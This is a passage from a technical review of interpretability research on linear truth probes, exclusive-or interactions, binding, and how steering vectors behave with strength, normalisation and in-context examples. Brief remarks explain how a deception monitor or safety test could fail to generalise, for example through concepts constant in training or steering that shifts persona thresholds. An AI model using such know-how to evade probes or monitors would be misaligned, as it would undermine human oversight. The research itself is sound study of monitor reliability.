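In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that truth probes can perform badly on negated statements. Their probes were small neural networks, each reading one of three late layers of LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. After training on other topics, the probes classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy, but negated versions of those facts with only 37–41%. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. If the probes had given every negated fact the same label as the original, their accuracy would have been about 18%, so they had apparently learned a mixture of features, some of which still tracked truth under negation.

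Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with labelled negations from the other topic. Accuracy on the negated statements was only 53–63%, and they concluded that the probes had probably found something that merely correlates with truth. But the probes tested on facts had only 550 added negations, about 3% of their training data. In the worked example, a difference-in-means probe would need more than 28% negated sentences before it got them right. A neural network can learn from rarer examples than that, so the scarcity of negations may be only part of the reason for the low accuracy.

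Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with the two directions t_G and t_P, which they found in models from the Gemma and Llama families. Their classifier, trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. On this account, the earlier probes failed because their training data didn't separate the two directions, and a linear probe trained on better data can succeed.

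How well truth probes transfer to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, in eight Llama models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. They counted anything above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient because 0.5 is guessing. By this standard, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics.

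Bao and colleagues took this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In their control with randomised weights, probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 for facts about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

However, Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

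Poulis and colleagues traced the change to the relative sizes of the two terms. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, the formula above predicts a clear reversal at layer 7 and a useless probe at layer 12, where |t_G|² − |t_P|² is zero. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it stores truth.

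Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version at layers 12 and 13, close to the crossover, so their probes might have transferred better a few layers later. Some of the 70B model's apparent advantage could therefore come from the choice of layer.

The order of events makes sense if t_P represents whether the city and country match. The model can match Paris with France early, but it needs further steps to combine this with the "not". A probe trained on affirmative sentences would therefore detect matching in the early layers, which is the same as truth only for affirmative sentences.

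The same reversal occurs in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) put each fact into four forms, as in the table above. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The directions separating true from false in affirmative and in negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415. If true and false sentences are equally far apart in both cases, this cosine implies that t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G, close to the worked example.

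Vicidomini also looked for the strongest direction in the differences between true and false sentences, using a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs without labeling which were which. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P but only 0.157 with t_G. So halfway through this model the interaction is still larger than the general truth signal, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two were equal three eighths of the way through. Weaker models may process negation later or less completely, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

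### Other contexts that change the truth direction

Negation is an extreme case because it reverses the answer. Other changes of context rotate or stretch the truth vector, which separates true from false statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared this vector with and without added context in four models. The two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and moved closer together in the middle layers. Adding context also generally made the vector longer. A change in length is also an interaction, but it doesn't harm classification because true statements stay on the correct side. Rotation does more harm. For a fixed probe aligned with the original vector, a rotation of 60° halves the gap between true and false statements, 90° removes it, and a larger rotation reverses it.

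Instructions can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting probes were almost perpendicular to probes trained on plain statements. Without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals, so the question alone did not cause the change. Probes trained with differently worded instructions were very similar to one another and transferred better between subjects than probes trained without instructions. For example, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

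The angle between two trained probes is weaker evidence of interaction than the angle between two differences in means. Training gives little weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, so a probe's weights can change between contexts even when the truth vector stays the same. Testing whether a probe transfers from one context to another is more direct. Poulis and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at some layers when they applied probes trained on plain statements of simple facts to the instructed versions, so at those layers the difference between contexts affected the probes' readings as well as the angles between them.

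A probe trained to tell whether two listed cities are both in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on harder statements about how many of five cities are in a country. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the activations contained a linear signal for truth, but in a different direction from the one found with the easier task.

### Exclusive-or

There is an obvious reason for a model to combine truth with negation. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that linear probes can also read combinations of concepts that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Marks was trying to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, that models which represent two concepts linearly also tend to represent their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two is present. (Shah had not claimed that this holds for every pair.)

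Exclusive-or, meaning that exactly one of two concepts is present, is a sharp test of additive encoding. If the concepts add, a linear probe's score with both plus its score with neither equals the sum of its two scores with one concept each. To detect exclusive-or, both one-concept scores must be above the probe's threshold and the other two below it, which would make the sums unequal. The probe can therefore classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, for example by detecting whether either concept is present. With equal numbers of each combination, that gives 75% accuracy, and reliably higher accuracy is evidence that the concepts interact.

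Marks took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then trained probes on 80% of the activations from layer 14 of Llama-2-13B, taken at the full stop that ended each statement, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The probes could identify the speaker, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also identify the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" (whether exactly one of the two was present) almost perfectly, although it has no obvious use to the model.

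The result held in several variations. Marks centered the negated and affirmative statements separately, subtracting each group's average activation, so that no linear probe could detect "not" by itself. Probes could still read the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice". In another dataset, random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and probes could also read the exclusive-or of the two word choices.

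The exclusive-or combination seems to come from computations that the model learned in training, rather than arising by chance as it might in any large non-linear network. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps many of their statistical properties but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since these depend on single words, but they no longer beat 75% on the exclusive-or.

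Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which commenters traced to the dataset being small and almost exactly balanced. If the training portion happened to contain mostly true statements about India, the test portion had to contain mostly false ones, so a probe that had learned to associate India with truth would do worse than guessing. When Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, the accuracies far below 50% disappeared. This flaw lowers the measured accuracy of probes, so it cannot explain the near-perfect results.

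A replication with weaker results is more of a concern. Another researcher put the same two names in front of product reviews and trained probes on 100,000 of them, using a different, unnamed model. The probes identified the speaker and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but they identified the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75% accuracy, which is no better than additive encoding would allow. The researcher called this result preliminary. Together, the experiments show that unexpected interactions exist in at least one model, but not that every pair of concepts has one.

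An interaction can be small and still be readable by a probe. Llama-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and a small but consistent difference along a direction with little noise is enough for an accurate probe. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the 1st and "Alice" in the 3rd, but their exclusive-or appeared only from about the 6th onwards.

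The comments also include a proposed mechanism for these small differences. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, have a limited amount of attention to distribute. If the same head helps copy both "Alice" and "not", it copies each less strongly when both are present. The contribution of "Alice" then depends slightly on whether "not" is present, which is an interaction even though it doesn't help the model.

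Newgas (2025) has since used a toy model, in *Compressed Computation*, to show how exclusive-or can become readable as a side effect. Newgas trained a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons to report, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were active. Each neuron learned to give every input one of only two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, in no particular pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to which weight they give to each. The groups respond differently to the four possible combinations of the inputs, so a weighted sum of their responses can reproduce "and", exclusive-or or any other function of the two. The approximate responses Newgas lists for the four groups imply that reading exclusive-or takes weights at least twice as large overall as reading a plain input. The usual training methods penalise large weights, so they will favour the plain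 input when a probe could use either.

### Concepts that stay constant in training

Marks was less worried about probes for exclusive-or itself than about what such interactions do to ordinary probes. Suppose an engineer wants to detect concept a, and that some unrelated concept b never occurs in the training data. With each concept coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, Shu's formula for two colours applies here too:

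h = μ + aA + bB + abI

Throughout the training data b = −1, so the activation varies with a along A − I, and a difference-in-means probe points in that direction. If A and I are perpendicular, a changes the score by ±(|A|² + |I|²) in training and by ±(|A|² − |I|²) when b is present. If A and I are also equally long, the probe works perfectly in training but is no better than guessing when b is present.

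This is the same calculation as for truth and negation, with I in the role of t_P. The usual check for bad probes, which is to look for concepts that correlate with the target in the training data, would miss b because b is constant there and so cannot correlate with the target. To be safe, an engineer would have to vary every concept that the model might combine with the target. If a deception monitor fails on new data, one possible cause is a concept like b that was constant in its training set.

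Probes often work outside their training data, which would hardly ever happen if interactions were always as large as the concepts' own contributions. Shah attributed this to derived features, such as an exclusive-or, being less salient than basic ones, meaning that activations vary less along their directions. Representing basic features strongly is more useful to a model, and combinations that arise by accident should become weaker as they involve more concepts. With I half as long as A, the effect of a on the score falls from ±1.25 to ±0.75 when b appears, so the probe loses 40% of its margin but still gives the right answer unless there is a lot of noise.

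In one dataset, a truth probe trained on Llama-2-13B's activations for statements from "Alice" also worked on statements from "Bob", but a probe trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones. The model's encoding of truth must therefore depend little on who is speaking but strongly on whether the statement is negated.

Small interactions can still add up. Suppose that |A| = 1 and that ten unrelated concepts stay constant in training. Each has an interaction vector of length 0.3, and A and these vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The target then changes the probe's score by ±1.9 in training, but by only ±1.0 if five of the ten concepts change and ±0.1 if all ten do. Such a probe gets gradually worse as the data move away from the training set, which is how Marks described the usual behaviour of probes.

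Shah considered the problem at least partly familiar, because a and the product ab are perfectly correlated in the training data and the probe has learned an ordinary spurious correlation. Marks agreed but thought this one was harder to fix, because a designer can list the plausible correlates of a concept but not every possible combination of concepts. N yes/no features have about 2^N such combinations. Shah replied that combinations of many concepts are probably too faint to matter.

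In the later work on truth, the product of truth and polarity accounts for almost four times as much variation as truth does at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the product records whether a city and country match, then it is the basic feature, and the model has to derive truth. Shah had allowed that a combination can be as prominent as any other feature if it is useful to the model. Salience is therefore a reason to expect most accidental interactions to be small, but it gives little reason to expect this when the model has a use for the combination.

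### Binding

A model sometimes needs interactions between concepts to keep track of which attributes belong to which things, a task called binding. If the model only added concept vectors, "a red square and a blue circle" and "a red circle and a blue square" would have the same sum, red + square + blue + circle. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, could recover from this sum which shape is red.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models track which attribute belongs to which object by adding matching tags to their activations. In their account, when a text describes a red square and a blue circle, the activation at "square" is a vector for squares plus a tag E₁, and the activation at "red" is a vector for red plus a tag A₁. "Circle" and "blue" get the tags E₂ and A₂. To say what colour the square is, the model finds the colour whose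 tag matches the square's.

The tags were estimated by averaging, across many prompts, the differences between the activations of items in different places. Random vectors did not work as tags, but vectors between two tags, or further out along the same line, often did. This suggests that the tags come from a continuous subspace rather than a fixed list. The models reliably distinguished tags that were far apart but tended to confuse those that were close together.

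Each activation in this scheme is the sum of a word's meaning and a tag, so the encoding at each position is additive. The interaction arises when the model compares tags. With two possible tags coded +1 and −1, a colour belongs to a shape when the product of their tags is +1. Whether the tags differ is an exclusive-or, so a linear probe given both activations side by side can detect a match with at most 75% accuracy, even when each tag is perfectly readable. An attention head does not have this limit, because it scores pairs of positions by multiplying their activations. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that some heads use this multiplication to compare tags. Such comparisons would also explain why Shu found strong interactions between the colours of two people in the output of the attention component, where the result would first appear.

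*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that tags based on position are only part of the mechanism. Retrieval by position worked well for things mentioned near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it (in "Ann loves pie", finding "Ann" through "pie"), and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item. A probe or intervention that targets only the positional tags will therefore miss some of the information the model uses, particularly in long lists.

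A model can also store a binding at a single position by giving each combination its own direction. An old proposal, the tensor product representation, pairs each "filler" (such as "dog") with a "role" (such as subject or object). It multiplies every coordinate of the filler's vector by every coordinate of the role's vector, then adds the results for all the pairs in the sentence, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different sums. The encoding is additive over filler–role pairs but not over fillers and roles separately, because "dog" contributes a different vector as subject than as object. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear function can still extract the filler of each role.

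*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested this idea on small networks that encode sequences of numbers, on sentence embeddings and on the last layer of a language model. Linear probes identified subjects, verbs and objects with high accuracy in every model tested on sentences. Probes built directly from a fitted tensor product representation offered an explanation of why the trained probes work.

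A linear probe can still work when an interaction has its own direction, provided that the training data vary the two concepts independently. Suppose that colour, shape and their interaction have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that an engineer wants to detect red squares. If the training data contain only red squares and blue circles, the interaction has the same value in both groups and cancels out of the difference in means. The resulting probe scores red squares at 2, blue circles at −2, and the other two combinations at 0. If the data contain all four combinations in equal numbers, the probe also gives weight to the interaction, and scores red squares at 3 and each of the other three combinations at −1.

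## How the effect of one steering vector changes with strength and prompt

Adding αv to an activation changes that activation in proportion to α, but the layers that follow are non-linear. Doubling α therefore does not necessarily double the change in the output, and the same vector can affect two prompts differently.

### Normalisation

Each transformer layer has an attention component followed by an MLP. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces a steering vector through these components. Each component receives a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. The vector therefore remains in the stream at full length up to the last layer, but it affects attention, neurons and the final token scores only through the normalised copies.

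Normalisation gives all activations roughly the same length. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each activation by its length, multiplies it by a constant, and then rescales each coordinate by a learned weight. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. Ignoring the learned weights, the share of each after normalisation is its length divided by the length of the two vectors' sum.

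| Length of steering vector | Total length | Vector's share | Original activation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Raising the strength from 20 to 40 adds little to the vector's share but nearly halves what remains of the original activation. Further increases at high strengths therefore mostly erase information about the prompt. The vector's share is also smaller when the original activation is longer. A vector of length 10 has a share of 0.89 if the activation has length 5, and 0.45 if it has length 20.

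Adding a second vector weakens the first. If the activation and both vectors have length 10 and are perpendicular to one another, the second raises the total length to 17.3 and lowers the first vector's share of it from 0.71 to 0.58. The share is 0 whenever the first vector is absent, so the interaction in the two-by-two test is 0.58 − 0.71 = −0.13. The two directions don't overlap, so this is a true interaction and not interference.

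At extreme strengths, normalisation removes the prompt's influence altogether. Each layer's input has a fixed length, which keeps its output bounded, so a large enough αv outweighs everything that the layers add. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when the vector is added at every position, the next-token scores approach those that the normalised vector would produce by itself as the strength grows. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens.

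### Thresholds in attention and gated neurons

An attention head scores each earlier position, then uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are two positions and the first scores 4 below the second, so it gets 2% of the weight. If steering raises the first score by 2 for each unit of strength α, the first position's weight becomes 12% at α = 1, 50% at α = 2, 88% at α = 3 and 98% at α = 4. The head switches from copying one position to copying the other over a fairly narrow range of strengths, and increasing α beyond that range changes almost nothing.

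Attention can saturate quickly under a related method. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes steering that multiplies attention keys, the vectors used to compute attention scores, by a constant factor. As the factor rose, the resulting shift in the model's activations levelled off almost at once, whereas steering more layers increased the shift gradually.

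The neurons in an MLP also have thresholds. In many current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which is a gate that stays close to zero when its input is negative. If a prompt gives the gate an input of −3 and steering adds 2 per unit of α, the neuron's output stays close to zero until α reaches 1.5. If the prompt gives an input of −1, the gate opens at α = 0.5, and if it gives +1, the gate is already open without steering. Once the gate is open, a vector that also raises the other number makes the neuron's output grow with the square of α, until normalisation limits it.

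A layer contains thousands of neurons with different thresholds. Their combined response could be smooth if the thresholds are well spread, or abrupt if many neurons activate at about the same steering strength, so its shape has to be measured.

### Strength-response curves

Probabilities can rise and fall with α even in a model without any of these thresholds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the steered activation directly determines the token scores. In this model, steering with a difference in means adds αM to a token's score, where M measures how much more likely the token is after text with the target concept than after text without it.

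For example, suppose that "the", "happy" and "ecstatic" have scores of 5, 0 and −6, and that a unit of steering raises them by 0, 2 and 3. The probability of "happy" is 0.7% without steering, 84% at α = 4 and only 2% at α = 10, where "ecstatic" has 98%. The difference between any two scores changes linearly with α. In the simplified model, every token's probability peaks at some finite α, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. The peaks come at different strengths for different prompts, so no single α is best for all prompts.

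According to the analysis, steering with a small α also raises the model's average prediction loss in proportion to α². Halving α therefore halves the shift in token scores but cuts the added loss to a quarter.

Experiments on eleven models and twelve concepts mostly matched the theory. At each strength, a judge model checked 32 completions of each of 12 prompts for the concept, and the share that expressed it usually followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose quadratically near α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

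Steering strength can affect whole answers differently from the next token. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence kept falling as strength increased. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. The decline is compatible with an S-shaped curve for the next token, because steering can keep making words about joy more likely until the answer is only a string of such words and no longer reads as joyful.

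### Error-correcting basins

Several groups have found that later layers partly absorb changes to an activation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models, which they called "the hydra effect". In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, and Janiak and colleagues described "stable regions" in the residual stream. In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim studied where the plateaus emerge and found evidence that they emerge mainly in the MLPs.

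In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) developed these observations into a broader account of steering, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation in a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, passed every point on the resulting circle through one or more layers, and measured how fast the output moved per degree of rotation. Slow movement means that the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together relative to the surrounding space, and fast movement means that they pull them apart. Moving activations along straight lines worked less well, because a layer adds a nearly constant vector to very long activations, as expected from normalisation.

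Activations from real text lay in slow regions, which Finlayson and colleagues call basins, with the fastest movement about 90° away on either side. On a circle through two real activations, each usually had its own basin, with a fast stretch, or barrier, between them. Random synthetic activations with the same averages and correlations generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. This is compatible with additive encoding, because a sum of a few active concept vectors would also differ from random noise with the same averages and correlations.

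The evidence that layers correct errors is less direct. The residual stream carries any added vector forward, so later layers can only undo it by writing a vector that points the opposite way. Real activations usually get somewhat longer from layer to layer, but synthetic ones often got shorter, so the layers must have been writing vectors that opposed them. After more layers, the growth of the synthetic activations approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the layers had moved them back towards the normal region. But similar growth is only indirect evidence of this, and some of the experiments removed the preceding text, which left attention with little context to use.

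On this account, a weak push leaves an activation in its basin, where later layers reduce the effect, while a stronger push moves it into a basin with different behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations during an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin, and those during a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in another, further along the refusal direction. Moving only the first token's activation in the sky answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse. Later tokens' activations then landed in the refusal basin without further steering, although that may simply be because the model was already continuing a refusal.

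The researchers ran a more quantitative test with languages. Activations for English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. When the researchers rotated an English activation towards Chinese, the model's most likely next token switched to Chinese in the second basin. They therefore chose the steering strength separately for each token, so that the steered activation landed at the slowest point of the target basin. The table gives the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was Chinese.

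| Choice of strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Slowest point of the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by search | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength, and aiming for the basin added one to three percentage points. An additive account would also predict some gain from choosing strengths individually, because tokens start at different distances from the point where Chinese becomes more likely than English, but it would not predict the uneven speed. Finlayson and colleagues measured speed in the activations, before conversion to probabilities, so the S-shape of the probability curve cannot have produced the unevenness. Their measurement does not show whether the log-odds of the output also jump at the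 boundaries, and the evidence on log-odds looks much smoother.

### Steering and prompt examples add in log-odds

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour much as steering does. If a user shows a model many answers typical of a narcissist, it starts to answer like one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as ways of shifting the model's belief in a concept, here a persona. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In their model, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence:

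log-odds of the persona = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting value, a is the effect of a unit of steering, N is the number of examples, and γ and k describe how evidence accumulates. The exponent k is below 1 because each additional example adds less than the one before. The formula contains no product of α and N, so the effect of steering on this scale does not depend on the number of examples.

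Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. They varied the steering strength and gave the model up to 128 examples. At strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become more likely than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, though the second correlation was 0.91 for Qwen. For traits the model was already inclined to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation for probabilities was 0.87.

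The formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Much stronger steering moved the probability of the persona's answer towards 50%, even after many examples. One simple explanation is that, because of normalisation, very strong steering stops the model's answers from depending on the prompt. The persona would answer "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so such a model would match it half the time.

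Smooth addition of this kind can look like a sudden switch. Suppose the log-odds are −6 + aα + √N. Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. The first 16 examples seem to do little, and then behaviour changes quickly. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the halfway point from 36 examples to 16, and one that adds 4 lowers it to 4. A safety test with a few examples and no steering would not show how close the model is to changing its behaviour. If the model always gives its more likely answer, the switch is completely abrupt. The first few words of a longer response may also determine the rest.

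Sudden changes in behaviour therefore don't prove that basins exist, and the good fits don't rule them out. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples per setting, and they note that their model fits averages better than raw data. If each prompt switched abruptly at its own steering strength, and those strengths followed the right bell-shaped distribution, the average would follow the same S-shaped curve. A high correlation is also compatible with a modest interaction between steering and examples, especially when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A stricter test would measure the log-odds on individual prompts and check whether adding a term for the product of steering and examples improves the predictions.

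In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) measured log-odds prompt by prompt, but for cues in the prompt rather than steering vectors. They gave a model a list of ten animals and asked whether it preferred the number 5 or 7. Each place could hold one of two animals, giving 1,024 possible lists, and they recorded the exact log-odds for every list. If the two animals in each place are coded as +1 and −1, the variation in the log-odds splits exactly into ten single effects, 45 pairwise effects, 120 three-way effects and so on.

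In Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 16 random choices of animals, single effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance, pairwise effects for 9.5%, and three-way and higher effects for the remaining 3.2%. Since there are more pairs than single animals, a typical pairwise effect was about a sixth as large as a typical single effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, single and pairwise effects together accounted for 95.2% of the variance. The cues' effects on the output were close to additive even though the cues had passed through every non-linear step in the model.

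One reason may be that the cues are weak. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range, so the effects of small changes should nearly add even in a model with strong interactions elsewhere. An effective steering vector is often a much larger change, and the same model could have sharp boundaries further out.

### Why steering works on some prompts and not others

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported average effects, but in 2024 Tan and colleagues showed that the effect varied a lot across behaviours and prompts. For questions with two possible answers, they measured the difference between the answers' scores (logits), which equals the log-odds of one answer over the other. They defined steerability as the slope of the average difference against steering strength. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, and on many prompts the vector had the opposite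 of the intended effect.

Braun examined 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven types of training prompt. Steering had a positive average effect with all seven, but it shifted the model in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test prompts, depending on the type. For individual behaviours, the proportion ranged from 3% to 50%.

Steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so they partly cancel when their directions vary. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The separation between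 positive and negative examples along the steering vector also predicted how well steering worked. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai combine both ideas in a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average difference with the spread within each group. The ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. Pooled over six models, the correlation was still 0.74 when they removed average differences between datasets or, separately, between layers. Without these controls, the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability, which is averaged over test prompts.

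Geometry also helps to predict which SAE features need a stronger push. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features related to refusal and looked for the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the SAE's dictionary tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the geometric measure most strongly correlated with required strength was similarity to the closest neighbour, at −0.27. Plain addition could produce this pattern, because pushing along one direction also pushes along those that overlap with it, and the neighbours of a refusal feature may promote refusal too. The geometric measures helped to rank features by required strength but barely predicted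 the actual values, so an engineer can't use them to set a strength.

Additive accounts can therefore explain much of the variation between behaviours and between vectors. Different starting points can also explain why prompts flip at different strengths, but not why some prompts moved the wrong way. Tan and Braun measured changes in log-odds, and if effects add, those changes do not depend on the starting point.

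The question format could account for some of the prompts that move the wrong way. In a multiple-choice dataset, the target answer, which shows the behaviour, is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B). Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour but, because of an imbalance in its training data, also adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing (A). It shifts the target answer by +4 when that answer is (A) and by −2 when it is (B). If the dataset is balanced, half the prompts move the wrong way even though the two effects add exactly. The same mechanism can make training pairs disagree. Suppose the behaviour contributes a vector of length 1 to each pair's difference, and the letter contributes a perpendicular vector of length 1.73 whose sign depends on whether the target answer is (A) or (B). In a balanced dataset, the letter vectors cancel in the average, so each difference is twice as long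 as the average. Disagreement between pairs is therefore weak evidence for Braun's interpretation that the behaviour itself has a non-linear representation.

Normalisation can also reverse an effect. For example, an activation and a steering vector might be perpendicular and both have length 10, with the vector adding 3 to the score for a behaviour. On a prompt where the score starts at −8, steering raises the normalised score from −0.80 to −0.35. On a prompt where it starts at 8, steering raises the score to 11, but dividing by the new length of 14.1 gives a normalised score of 0.78, slightly below the original 0.80. If normalisation were the main cause of wrong-way effects, they would occur mostly on prompts where the model already favoured the behaviour. If the letters were the cause, the effects would vary with the target letter. Sorting the failures by the model's initial preference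 and by target letter would show how much each cause contributes.

Steering failures do not depend on the prompt alone. Braun's seven ways of writing the training prompts gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one vector were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The prompts that responded were much less consistent between vectors, and for some pairs of vectors the correlation across prompts was negative. If certain prompts resisted steering because their activations lay deep inside a basin, we would expect different vectors for the same behaviour to fail on the same prompts more consistently than this. The failures seem to depend on the combination of vector and prompt, which fits the cylindrical account of Gao and colleagues and any account in which the model encodes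 the behaviour differently in different contexts.

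## Whether the effects of separate features add up

The non-linear steps that make one steering vector's effect uneven can also make the combined effect of two vectors differ from the sum of their separate effects. A short calculation gives the approximate size of this difference.

### The second-order interaction

Let f(h) be an output of the model, such as its log-odds of refusing, as a function of the activation h at one layer. For a small change u,

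f(h + u) ≈ f(h) + g·u + ½uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast f changes with each coordinate of h. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as h moves. In the two-by-two test for u and v, the terms with f(h) and g cancel, which leaves

½(u + v)ᵀH(u + v) − ½uᵀHu − ½vᵀHv = uᵀHv

The interaction is therefore the amount by which adding v changes the slope of f in the direction of u. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved an exact version for changes of any size, in which H is averaged over the parallelogram with corners h, h + u, h + v and h + u + v. The interaction is at most the product of the lengths of u and v and the greatest curvature of f inside that parallelogram.

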